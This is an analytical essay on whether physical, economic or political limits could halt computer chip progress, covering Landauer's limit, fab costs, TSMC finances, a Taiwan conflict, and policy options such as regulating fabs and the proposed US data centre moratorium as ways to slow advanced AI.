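There is a lower bound on the energy of computing that doesn't depend on transistors at all. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states (0 and 1) become one. The memory has become more orderly, so by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must become less so, and they do this by taking up heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961. With k for Boltzmann's constant and T for the absolute temperature, at 300 kelvin (27 °C) it is

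kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

Nvidia's B300 draws 1,100 watts and performs up to 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, according to specifications that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected. That works out to 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, or 27 million times the Landauer limit.

That overstates the room for improvement, because one operation erases many bits. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three combinations, and the gate keeps no record of which. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes dozens of such gates. Ho and colleagues estimate that a minimal multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in a given operation, and that control circuits could bring the total to up to 3,000 switches. If each switch erases one bit, the B300 is between 9,000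 and 900,000 times above the Landauer limit. This fits with an October 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, which, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), put today's chips less than six orders of magnitude above the limit.

No useful chip could run at the floor either, because with an energy barrier of only kT ln 2 between 0 and 1, random thermal motion would flip bits all the time. Reliable switching takes ten to a hundred times more energy, and the wires use energy too. Ho and colleagues added up switching, wires and leakage and calculated a ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule for conventional chips, which they described in 2023 as roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time.

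The same ceiling is about 370 times the energy efficiency of the B300. This gap is larger than the 200-fold figure from 2023 because of what that figure assumes about 4-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, and the 200-fold figure makes sense only if the same chip could perform about sixteen times as many at 4 bits. It might do so if the size of a multiplier depended on the square of the number's length. The B300, which does support 4-bit operations, performs nine times as many of them per joule as the H100 performs at 16 bits.

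If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year from the B300 onwards, it will reach the ceiling in about 2043, or in about 2048 at 29% a year. Ho and colleagues aimed to estimate the ceiling only to within a factor of ten, which widens the range to 2036–2057. Progress would presumably slow well before reaching the ceiling, since the last few doublings require nearly perfect circuits.

Chen and colleagues, a group from universities and companies including Nvidia and Google, call for AI training and inference to become 1,000 times more efficient within ten years. If Ho and colleagues are right about the ceiling, conventional hardware can't supply all of that. Ten more years of improvement at 40% a year would bring a factor of 29, and the remaining factor of 35 would have to come from better algorithms or a different kind of machine.

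### Reversible, optical and analogue computing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erases anything can avoid it. Reversible circuits keep enough information to run each step backwards, and they recover most of the electrical energy instead of turning it into heat. To do so they have to move charge gradually, which makes them slower, and designers would have to rework the whole chip. Course notes from the University of Cambridge give 2050 as the date by which the industry will need reversible logic. That calculation assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months. The present rate is slower, so the date would be later.

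Optical computers use light instead of electric current. Optical switches in laboratories are very fast, but the channels that guide the light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide, so a chip can't hold many of them. Light is better at carrying data than at calculating, and imec plans optical links inside the chip package from around 2030.

Analogue chips use the physics of their circuits to do arithmetic. A multiplication that takes tens to hundreds of transistors in a digital chip may need only a handful of components in an analogue one, according to Aifer and colleagues, several of whom work at Normal Computing, a company that develops such hardware. But analogue chips are noisier and less flexible. Aifer and colleagues also point out that if an analogue chip takes over the work that fills 90% of a job's running time, the whole job gets at most ten times faster, because the rest still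 runs at its original speed.

None of these alternatives has replaced the digital chip in large-scale AI. Any of them could end a plateau in hardware progress, though a government would probably have years of warning because new transistors take so long to get from the laboratory to the factory.

### When could each kind of progress stop?

Transistor density could stop increasing as early as about 2030 if stacking transistors turns out to be impractical. imec expects gate spacing to level off around then, and in 2023 Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's international roadmap, expected lithography to reach its limits around 2029. imec expects stacking to work and density to keep increasing until at least 2041, while IBM speaks of "at least a decade of future scaling". Both are developing the technology, which gives them a reason to be optimistic. Even if they succeed, density would grow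 by something like 10% a year, which looks a lot like a plateau by past standards.

Improvements in energy efficiency could slow noticeably around 2030, once designers have used up the gains from shorter number formats and specialised circuits. They are more likely to stop completely between the late 2030s and the 2050s, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate of the ceiling on efficiency. Koomey expects further gains from smaller switches and better software, but thinks they will require changes in technology, organisation and business models.

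The end of growth in price-performance is the hardest to predict, because it also depends on what fabs cost and what Nvidia charges. Constantin's pessimistic scenario had the speed of chips level off by 2030, and a more hopeful one had Moore's law continue until 2040 through stacking. The figures since 2023 show no sign of levelling off by 2030, though most of the growth came from a single generation of chips. Physics makes a marked slowdown in the 2030s likely and a complete stop before 2035 unlikely. If price-performance kept growing at 49% a year until the end of 2035 and then stopped, a dollar would buy 36 times as much computing power as at the end of 2026. A training run that takes 20,000 chips today would then cost as much as one that takes about 550 chips today.

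## Could rising costs stop chip progress first?

Chipmakers pay for a new process node years before it earns anything, so progress could end before it reaches physical limits if no company expected to get its money back. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder who formulated Moore's law, came to worry about this more than about physics. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), he predicted that "financial realities" would increasingly determine the pace of progress. Costs have since risen more slowly than he feared, and AI has brought the industry more money than ever. A slump or a war could interrupt chip progress for some years, but costs seem unlikely to cause a lasting halt before physical limits do.

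### Rock's law and the price of a fab

Rock's law holds that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) recounts that Moore attributed it to Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel. A typical machine for a fab cost about $12,000 when Intel started in 1968, and Moore expected the price to reach $12 million in the late 1990s, so it would double about every three years. Over the same period, the area of a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a fab cuts its chips, grew only sixteenfold.

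Fabs under construction in 1995 cost a little over $2 billion. The table compares the costs of later fabs with what Rock's law predicts from that starting point. The figures for 2004 and 2010 are from the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, and the 2025 figure is from an executive at Exyte, a fab construction company, quoted in Semiconductor Digest.

| Year | Predicted by Rock's law | Reported cost of a new fab |
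|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $2 billion | just over $2 billion |
| 2004 | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| 2010 | $27 billion | $5 billion |
| 2025 | $362 billion | over $20 billion |

Over the thirty years, the cost of a fab doubled about every nine years. General prices roughly doubled over the same period, so the real increase was about fivefold. Fabs cost about the same in 2004 as in 1995, but the price has since doubled about every six years. Some of the extra money buys more output, because today's standard wafers have more than twice the area of those in Moore's figures.

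The price of lithography machines has risen in a similar way, from Moore's figure of $12 million in the late 1990s to $40 million in 2009. IET's *The price of independence* puts a scanner at about $200 million now, so the price has doubled roughly every seven years.

Costs have stayed below the prediction partly because companies put off adopting machines they consider too expensive. TSMC plans to use High NA lithography only from 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production. High costs can therefore slow chip progress long before they stop it.

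### More researchers for every doubling

Research effort has risen more steadily. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as the growth rate of density, which they set at the constant 35% a year that Moore's law implies, divided by the number of researchers working on it. To estimate the number of researchers, they add up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divide by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of skilled people those budgets could have paid for.

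In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues report that this number grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving every ten years. The factor depends on which research they count. It is 8 if they weight each company's research budget by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, and 26 on a broader measure. For Intel alone it is 347, but that comparison starts when Intel was three years old.

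The industry has to double its research effort every decade to keep chip density growing at its old pace. If the number of researchers stayed constant instead, progress would slow but not stop. Density growth would fall from 35% a year to about 21% after ten years and 15% after twenty, assuming that rising density makes research harder at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured.

### What happens when transistors stop getting cheaper

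Transistors can get cheaper even as fabs get more expensive. The cost of a transistor is the cost of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it, so it falls whenever density rises faster than wafer cost. In 1995 a memory chip with over four million transistors sold for less than a single transistor had in 1960. Chip History's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) argued on these grounds that more expensive fabs had not stopped the fall in cost per transistor.

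Under imec's roadmap, transistor density rises by about 10% a year until 2038, so transistors get cheaper only if the cost of a finished wafer rises by less than that. The price of a fab has risen by nearly 12% a year since 2004. Wafer costs need not rise as fast, because larger fabs make more wafers and the fab is only part of what a wafer costs. But transistors could stop getting cheaper even if density rises as imec plans.

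Forecasters have expected rising costs to stop chip progress before. *Slowing Moore's Law* reproduces a consultant's 2012 estimate that a logic gate would cost more at 20 nm than at 28 nm, and possibly at 14 nm too. Chipmakers still continued to 2 nm, partly because customers also pay for speed and energy efficiency.

Customers who mainly want cheap chips have no reason to move to a new node once its transistors cost as much as those on the old node. A company that makes controllers for washing machines, for example, can stay on an old node indefinitely. Fewer customers then share the cost of developing the next node, so each has to pay more. Designing a complex chip at 14 nm would cost $200 million to $500 million, by the same consultant's estimate. The number of manufacturers also fell, from 20 at 130 nm to five at 22 and 20 nm.

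AI companies have a stronger reason to keep paying, though cheaper electricity is only a small part of it. According to Epoch AI, an H100 needs up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs about $6,000 over five years, compared with $25,000 for the chip. Halving the power needed for the same work would save only $3,000. But if the grid can't supply a data centre with more power, chips that are twice as efficient double the computing the site can do, which may be worth far more than the savings on electricity.

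### AI money pays for the next nodes

TSMC expects to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, up from the $52–56 billion it planned at the start of the year. It will spend 70–80% of this on its most advanced processes (van Gerven, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B*). Morningstar attributes the increase to the large cloud companies, which had raised their own budgets for 2027.

TSMC can afford the rising cost of new chip processes. According to a transcript of its October 2026 call with investors (张 2026, *台积电法说会*), the company invested $13.8 billion in the third quarter and took in $46.7 billion. Investment was therefore 30% of revenue, the bottom of TSMC's usual range, which Conversable Economist gives as 30–50%. TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction, and more customers were helping to develop its A14 process, due in 2028, than had helped with 2 nm at the same stage. The industry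 still appears to have reasons to build the next node.

Moore's deeper worry was that fab costs would outgrow revenue. Chip sales were about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and he doubted they could ever go much above 1%. WSTS, the industry's statistics body, now forecasts sales of $1.8 trillion in 2026 and $2.6 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027*, 2026). Those sales would be 1.5% and about 2% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion.

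Much of this growth comes from higher prices, however. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated in April that prices for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, would rise by 125% over the year, and flash storage prices by 234%. It expected prices not to ease much before late 2027. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that memory revenue would almost quadruple to $837 billion, while sales of all other chips would grow by 22% to $718 billion. Excluding memory, the industry is still well below Moore's ceiling.

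High memory prices make AI systems more expensive without making them faster, so price-performance could stall for a year or two even as density and energy efficiency improve. Chipmaking machines are also scarce. TSMC described their supply as tight, and Quartz (2026) cites a forecast that chipmakers will raise spending on equipment for standard-size wafers from $133 billion in 2026 to $151 billion in 2027. Such shortages slow the growth of total computing capacity, but they also generate profits that pay for new factories.

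### If AI investment collapsed

The chip industry now depends heavily on AI data centres, which Gartner expects to account for 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026 and more than 53% by 2030. At TSMC, high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, made up 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21%. In January, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that careless investment would be a disaster for the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*.

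If TSMC lost half of its high-performance computing sales, its quarterly revenue would fall from $46.7 billion to about $31 billion. That is slightly less than the $33.7 billion reported in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, when the company was already making 2 nm chips in volume. Even if none of its costs fell, TSMC would still make an operating profit of more than $11 billion a quarter, though it would make a loss if it lost all of its high-performance computing sales. It also holds $126 billion in cash and securities, enough for about two years of investment at the current record level.

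In a slump, TSMC would probably cancel factories before it cancelled research. New nodes might arrive a few years late. Weaker manufacturers might stop developing leading-edge chips, which would give TSMC less reason to hurry.

The industry can recover from a pause in investment, because the knowledge, the engineers and most of the suppliers are still there when demand returns. In 2014 Intel stopped work on Fab 42, which it had promoted as the most advanced high-volume chip factory, after spending about $1 billion of a projected $10 billion or more. The industry still went on to 14 nm and eventually to 2 nm. A lasting economic limit would mean that the next node would not repay its cost even when companies had plenty of customers. A pause could turn into such a limit only if it lasted long enough for key suppliers to close and their engineers to move to other work.

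A pause in chip progress would do little to make advanced AI controllable. If chips stopped improving for the next three years and then resumed their old pace, the cost of the training run in the earlier worked example would take about eight months longer to fall to $100,000. The delay would be even shorter if a slump lowered chip prices. Nvidia would probably have to cut its profit margins, and bankrupt data centres would sell their chips second-hand. Those sales would also move chips from a few large, visible sites to many smaller buyers. But a slump would leave less money for research on algorithms, which might delay dangerous systems more than the pause in chip design.

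### A war or blockade around Taiwan

Chip progress could also stop by accident. *Slowing Moore's Law* points out that Moore's law has held during an unusually peaceful period for the countries that make chips, so its steadiness is no evidence that it would survive a major war. TSMC is building up 2 nm production at two sites, both in Taiwan. Of the factories it plans for the next few years, 13 are in Taiwan and five or six are abroad. Its second fab in Arizona should start making 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027, and its second fab in Japan should do so in 2028.

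If Taiwan's fabs stopped, chips already installed elsewhere would keep working. The compute stock would grow much more slowly, and new chips would become so scarce that price-performance would get worse. Intel and Samsung could still make chips at the newest node, but they couldn't replace TSMC's output quickly.

Judging by TSMC's construction schedule, a first replacement fab would take perhaps two to three years at minimum. The shell of TSMC's second Arizona fab was finished by January 2026, about a year and a half before production is due to start, and the estimate also includes time to build the shell.

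Replacing the rest would depend on the supply of machines. TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona altogether, and according to Quartz, the building accounts for 20–30% of a fab's cost. If replacing the Taiwanese fabs cost as much as the Arizona plan, the equipment would come to roughly $200 billion, or a year and a half of global spending on such equipment. Other chipmakers would want machines too, and if the replacement fabs got half of the supply, equipping them would take three years. On this rough arithmetic, a full recovery in four to six years seems plausible, though it would take longer if TSMC's engineers couldn't leave Taiwan.

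A war over Taiwan would stop chip progress more completely than a slump would, though still only temporarily. Five years without better chips would lengthen the wait in the worked example by about 14 months. That extra time would be hard to use well, because the war would probably end any agreement under which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres.

### Can the compute stock keep growing until 2030?

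In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of several constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
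| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Steps that have to happen one after another | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. Its central estimate was that one developer could use chips equivalent to 100 million H100s, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The total stock of chips was equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, it would reach nearly 2 billion by the end of 2030, and 100 million would be about 5% of that.

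The power estimate depends on chips continuing to improve. Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, that shorter number formats would double efficiency again, and that training would last three times as long. The power requirement would therefore grow only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts. If chips had stopped becoming more energy-efficient in 2024, the same run would need about 23 gigawatts, nearly three times the 8 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected the best-supplied American company to obtain. A plateau in efficiency would make training runs reach the power limit sooner.

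Companies can ease the power limit by spending more, though with some delay. Epoch AI estimated that they could add a lot of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to, and that supplying power would cost about 40% as much as the chips. TSMC says power is not yet holding back its customers. It sends staff to check on construction and power supply at American data centres, and said in October that the results were good.

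In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say AI development could continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but could equally run into limits by then. By their figures, the compute that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, so spending accounts for more than two thirds of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale.

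Growth in the total stock of compute could continue after chips stop improving, or slow before then. If chip designs stopped improving but spending kept rising 2.5-fold a year, the stock would still grow very fast. If chip output also stopped rising, growth would fade within a few years. For example, a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents that had been growing 2.5-fold a year would include about 12 million sold in the latest year. Selling another 12 million the next year would increase the stock by 60%, and selling 12 million more the year after would increase it by less than 40%. If chips lasted six years, the stock would stop growing at 72 million.

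Growth in spending will probably slow before chips reach their physical limits. By Gartner's figures, AI data centres account for about $570 billion of chip sales in 2026. If those sales grew 2.5-fold a year, they would exceed $22 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's current annual output. Spending can't keep rising that fast for even four more years, while it is physically possible for chips to keep improving well into the 2030s.

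## Could governments stop chip progress on purpose?

The few countries that make leading-edge chips could stop chip progress if they all agreed to, because fabs are scarce, expensive and hard to hide. Agreement would be difficult because China would have to join, and every country would give up the economic gains from better chips. A ban on laboratory research might take five years or more to affect the chips on sale, while a limit on new AI chip designs could work within about a year. The closest current political proposal is an American moratorium on data centres, which would limit how many chips companies can install, but not how good those chips are.

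### Gwern's case for regulating fabs

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the case in *Slowing Moore's Law*, which first appeared in 2012. Gwern asked whether regulators could influence which kind of advanced AI arrives first, brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of a human brain) or AI that programmers write from scratch. Emulation depends mostly on raw computing power, with estimates from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second, while AI written from scratch might need far less if someone finds good algorithms. Slower chip progress would therefore delay emulation more. Gwern thought regulators might want this because many people considered emulated brains untrustworthy and dangerous.

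That distinction has not held up well because today's leading AI systems, though built from scratch by companies, turned out to need enormous amounts of compute. Fabs are therefore a better point of control over AI than Gwern supposed.

The rest of the argument applies to either kind of AI. In 2012, fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. Gwern argues that regulation would still work if it pushed chipmakers into smaller, more scattered plants, because it can't remove the economic causes of this concentration. A fab costs billions however few chips it makes, and manufacturers make chips better and more cheaply as they produce more. Smaller plants would spread the fixed cost over fewer chips and gain less experience, so chips would get more expensive and progress would slow.

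Secret fabs seem unlikely for similar reasons. One fab that Gwern mentions drew 55–65 megawatts, and one of Intel's has 400,000 square feet of clean rooms. Illegal drug laboratories survive because they are small and low-tech, unlike fabs. Gwern concludes that governments could slow chip progress but small groups of saboteurs couldn't, because companies would rebuild elsewhere within years.

A lack of competition might slow chip progress, leaving governments less to do. In *How would you stop Moore's Law*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter points out that rising fab costs could leave a single company making the best chips, with little incentive to improve them.

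Gwern asks only whether a halt is feasible and doesn't argue that it would be worth the harm. Computing power would stop getting cheaper, which would hurt makers of small, low-power devices and buyers in poor countries. Many businesses have made plans that depend on Moore's law continuing for decades. Slower economic growth would also cause deaths. Gwern thinks only a very solid case could justify these harms.

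### Would China carry on?

Gwern thought China was very unlikely to join a halt in chip progress. The Chinese government depends on economic growth for its authority, its large chip firms would lobby against any limit, and its officials tend to see international agreements as stacked against them. They also feel entitled to develop as the West did. One Chinese chip designer expected to catch up with Intel by about 2031. After that, a halt among America's allies would no longer be enough.

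Nuclear weapons are the more hopeful precedent. Early in the nuclear age most observers expected them to spread to many countries, but by 2012 Gwern counted only eight nuclear powers, and several countries had abandoned their weapons or programmes. The countries that acquired them later mostly built crude bombs. Gwern infers that governments can suppress the most advanced version of a technology much more easily than its early, simple versions. Halting chip progress would also require less of countries than disarmament does, because they could all keep the chips they already have.

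The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation leaves out who has to make the sacrifice. Non-proliferation mainly restrains countries that don't have nuclear weapons, while a chip halt would restrain the countries that lead in chipmaking, which profit most from continuing. Chips also earn their makers' countries a great deal of money, unlike nuclear weapons, which earn nothing.

Gwern also draws a less hopeful lesson from the same history. The United States declined to use force to stop the Soviet bomb, even though the danger was clear and American strategists had proposed doing so. Gwern therefore considers it practically certain that no country will ever attack fabs to delay AI, which leaves governments with agreement and economic pressure.

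### How long could restrictions last?

In 2026, a LessWrong post by Adam Scholl, a researcher at Missing Measures, started a debate about how long any restriction could delay advanced AI. Scholl thinks it is probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, on a laptop. Because today's inefficient training methods would need a great deal of hardware to do this, fairly light restrictions might slow AI considerably for now. His examples are bans on AI data centres or powerful chips, enforced about as intrusively as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. He wants governments to impose such restrictions, but expects them to delay superintelligence by only years or perhaps a few decades. To prevent it for centuries, governments would probably have to screen what individual laptops compute.

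Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that governments could act before a laptop can run a dangerous system. He argued that this will happen only if chips and algorithms keep improving, and that people can stop improving both while such a system still requires expensive hardware. He thought it would be more than a hundred years before the only options were total surveillance or an end to Moore's law. Governments could use that time to introduce chips that run only approved code, as games consoles do.

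Another participant thought 10 to 15 years was more likely. A cluster a hundred or even a thousand times as powerful as a laptop would barely look like a data centre, so a dangerous training run could escape notice without fitting on a laptop.

A rough calculation supports the shorter estimate if algorithms keep improving. One commenter guessed that a future laptop might perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as many as an H100, compared with 10²⁰ for a big training cluster today. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they close that 100,000-fold gap in ten and a half years, even if chips get no better than that laptop's. Habryka's century therefore depends mostly on stopping algorithmic progress. He was about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment in AI research would be enough to stop it, because independent researchers wouldn't get far.

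Nick Tarleton was less sure. He thought it more likely that someone could discover a much more efficient kind of AI through theory alone, and he noted that the participants differed in this assumption. Limits on chips would prevent this discovery if it required a long series of compute-intensive experiments, but not if someone could make it with pencil and paper.

One participant asked why banning chip and algorithm research would be easier than banning data centres. Habryka answered that it might not be. He claimed only that bans on this research could last for decades without serious violations of civil liberties.

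### Nuclear research as a precedent

Habryka's main example was nuclear research. He said the IAEA had heavily curtailed work on cheaper ways to build nuclear weapons, and that governments could do the same with algorithms. But the IAEA checks what countries do with nuclear material; most limits on research come from national secrecy laws. The comparison is still a useful test of what governments can suppress.

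Another commenter answered with the example of laser enrichment. Reactors and uranium bombs need uranium with an increased share of the isotope uranium-235. As Hecht explains in *Laser Isotope Enrichment*, isotopes of the same element absorb slightly different wavelengths of light, so a precisely tuned laser can excite one without exciting the others. A very cheap version would weaken nuclear controls much as better algorithms weaken control over AI. Yet the commenter believed that basic research on it is legal everywhere, and that officials would step in only when someone tried to build a working system.

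Governments have intervened earlier than that. The US Atomic Energy Commission began a classified study of laser enrichment in 1961, according to Hecht. Australian scientists developed a process called SILEX in 1992, and the US government classified it even though the information came from private research. FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* calls classifying private research extremely rare, but the Atomic Energy Act allows it. Ford (2011), in *From Rags to Enriches*, recalls that the IAEA caught Iran running secret laser enrichment experiments that violated its safeguards agreement.

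Even so, basic research has continued in the open. In *The Benefits and Risks of Laser Isotope Separation*, an article for the American Physical Society, a physicist describes a new way of separating isotopes with low-power lasers, based on work he had already presented in *Scientific American*. Suppliers are also hard to police. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* notes that laboratories, factories and hospitals use similar lasers, and that an enrichment plant could fit into an ordinary warehouse. There is also civilian demand. In *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?*, Wald urges the US Department of Energy to support the technology as a way to get more fuel from leftover uranium.

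Governments have had some success restricting the last steps towards a usable process, but much less restricting the science behind it. In AI those last steps are short, because a researcher can describe a better training method in a few pages and anyone with enough chips can try it the same day. Someone with a better laser for enriching uranium still needs the uranium, which governments also control. Chips are the equivalent in AI, so a ban on publishing algorithms would work best alongside limits on hardware.

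### Five possible targets

The table compares five things a government could restrict to slow chip progress. The delays are rough estimates based on companies' construction schedules and product plans.

| Target | What stops | Delay before it matters | Who must agree | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | Process nodes after those already in development | 5 years or more | All countries with advanced chip research | Eventually, everyone who buys electronics |
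| Lithography machines | New capacity at the leading nodes | 1–3 years | The Netherlands, and later any country that builds its own | Buyers of phones and laptops |
| New fabs | Growth in chip output | 2–3 years | Taiwan, South Korea, the US, Japan and China | Buyers of phones and laptops |
| AI chip designs | Faster and more efficient AI chips | About 1 year | The US and China | Scientists who use AI chips for simulations |
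| Total AI chip output | Growth in sales of AI chips | Months | Taiwan, South Korea, the US and China | Users of AI services |

Gwern expected Moore's law to end quickly if all research stopped, because manufacturers could get only a little more out of existing methods. But the industry has several years of improvements on the way. In the earlier worked example, the cost of a $100 million training run falls to $100,000 in 4.8 years, so a research ban that took five years to work would come too late to matter. For a run that costs $10 billion today, the ban would delay the fall to $100,000 by about eleven months. A ban on engineering work inside companies would take effect sooner, but inspectors would struggle to distinguish the banned work from the routine improvements that keep a fab running.

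Lithography is the narrowest bottleneck, since ASML makes every EUV machine. The Dutch government could in principle stop all sales of them, and chipmakers would then have trouble equipping new leading-edge fabs. But machines already in use would keep making chips, and designers could keep improving the chips. A milder rule might ban only High NA machines. TSMC doesn't plan to use those before 2030, so the ban would at first have little effect on the company or on chip progress.

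A ban on new fabs would have to cover existing ones as well, because companies can upgrade them. Intel spent $2.5 billion upgrading one in 2009 and 2010, according to Gwern. If the ban spared fabs under construction, output would keep growing for two or three years while companies finished them.

A limit on AI chip designs looks like the best of the five for slowing the fall in training costs. Much of the recent progress came from design rather than smaller transistors. American firms design most of the world's AI chips, so the US could do a lot without waiting for a treaty. Phones and laptops could keep improving. If the limit stopped all gains in price-performance after one year, it would add about 14 months in the $100 million example. But regulators would have to cap operations per watt and find some way to cap operations per dollar. If they capped only the speed of each chip, designers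 could sell more, cheaper chips that together did the same work.

A cap on total output would slow the growth of the compute stock without making chips worse. If the cap counted chips, and each year's chips were 40% faster than the last, the same number of chips would supply five times as much compute after five years. A cap on H100-equivalents would avoid this. Scarcity would also raise prices, and doubling chip prices would add about six months in the $100 million example. Regulators could enforce the cap through the few suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, which ordinary phones and laptops don't use.

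### A legal limit on transistor density

Before today's AI boom, Berglas wrote a paper, quoted by Gwern, that proposed a moratorium on faster computers: "Just make it illegal to build the chips". Berglas later stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

The most literal way to end Moore's law would be a legal limit on transistors per square millimetre. Inspectors could check compliance by buying a chip, opening it and examining it under an electron microscope, but they couldn't buy chips that a government made and kept for itself.

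A density limit would have a limited effect because density now contributes rather little to chip progress. imec plans for density to rise by about 10% a year, while the price-performance of AI chips has been rising by 49%. If a 10% gain in density also lets a dollar buy 10% more computing, a cap would reduce price-performance growth to about 35% a year, and the cost of the $100 million training run would take less than four months longer to fall to $100,000. Freezing the whole manufacturing process would do more, since each new process also makes transistors more energy-efficient.

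### The data centre moratorium

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar safeguards, according to w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026). Without that restriction, companies could install the chips abroad.

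A data centre moratorium limits the stock of compute without restricting chip design. The text in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* covers the "construction or upgrading" of new AI data centre projects, so it could also affect the quality of installed chips, depending on how officials interpret "upgrading". Ocasio-Cortez's House office said in June 2026 that the House version covers new data centres and the expansion of existing ones.

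If owners may still replace old chips with better ones, computing power can grow without any new buildings. With energy efficiency improving by 30–40% a year, a site with a fixed power supply doubles its computing power roughly every two to two and a half years. That is still growth, though much slower than the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in the world's total computing power. If a ban on "upgrading" also covers replacing chips, growth at those sites stops.

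A forecaster at the AI Futures Project estimated what would happen if AI developers' compute stopped growing. Under one colleague's assumptions, the group's model has AI automating coding in 2030. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, this happens in 2039 instead. If it stops at the start of 2029, the delay is only until March 2031. The first delay is much longer than those in the cost example because, in the model, researchers need growing amounts of compute to improve their algorithms. An American moratorium would achieve less, since other countries could keep building.

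In *AI 161 Part 2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz opposes a halt to data centre construction because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He also criticises the bill for banning construction until Congress passes safeguards. He argues that the bill should contain whatever safeguards Congress ought to pass, and that, given the state of Congress, a ban that lasts until it acts is in practice just a ban. He notes that keeping chips out of American data centres while refusing to export them makes sense if the aim is to stop the chips altogether, though the two policies may look contradictory.

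Political support for a moratorium on data centres has grown quickly. The idea still had few backers in Congress in July (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Data centres became a major issue in the November midterm elections. Soon afterwards, the Republican senator Josh Hawley called for a moratorium (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026), and leading House Democrats did the same within days (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

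Much of this support comes from anger about electricity bills and environmental damage. Hawley has also co-sponsored a bill that would make data centres provide their own power. If they did, many voters might lose interest in a moratorium, even though the data centres would be just as useful for training dangerous AI.

### Dismantling the supply chain

The most drastic option is to close the fabs that make AI chips and scrap their equipment. Unlike a plateau, this would eventually shrink the compute stock, because nobody could replace chips that wore out. But most of the stock is less than a year old, so if chips last six years, more than half of today's computing power would still be available five years after production ended.

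Rebuilding the fabs would probably take longer than recovering from a war over Taiwan, which would take four to six years, especially if governments had also closed the equipment suppliers and the engineers had moved to other jobs. Gwern argues that chip research would be useless without fabs, because engineers could make only small batches by hand. The history of nuclear weapons also suggests that rebuilding would be slow. Countries that built their own bombs didn't reproduce the most sophisticated American and Russian designs, partly because much of the necessary skill isn't written down.

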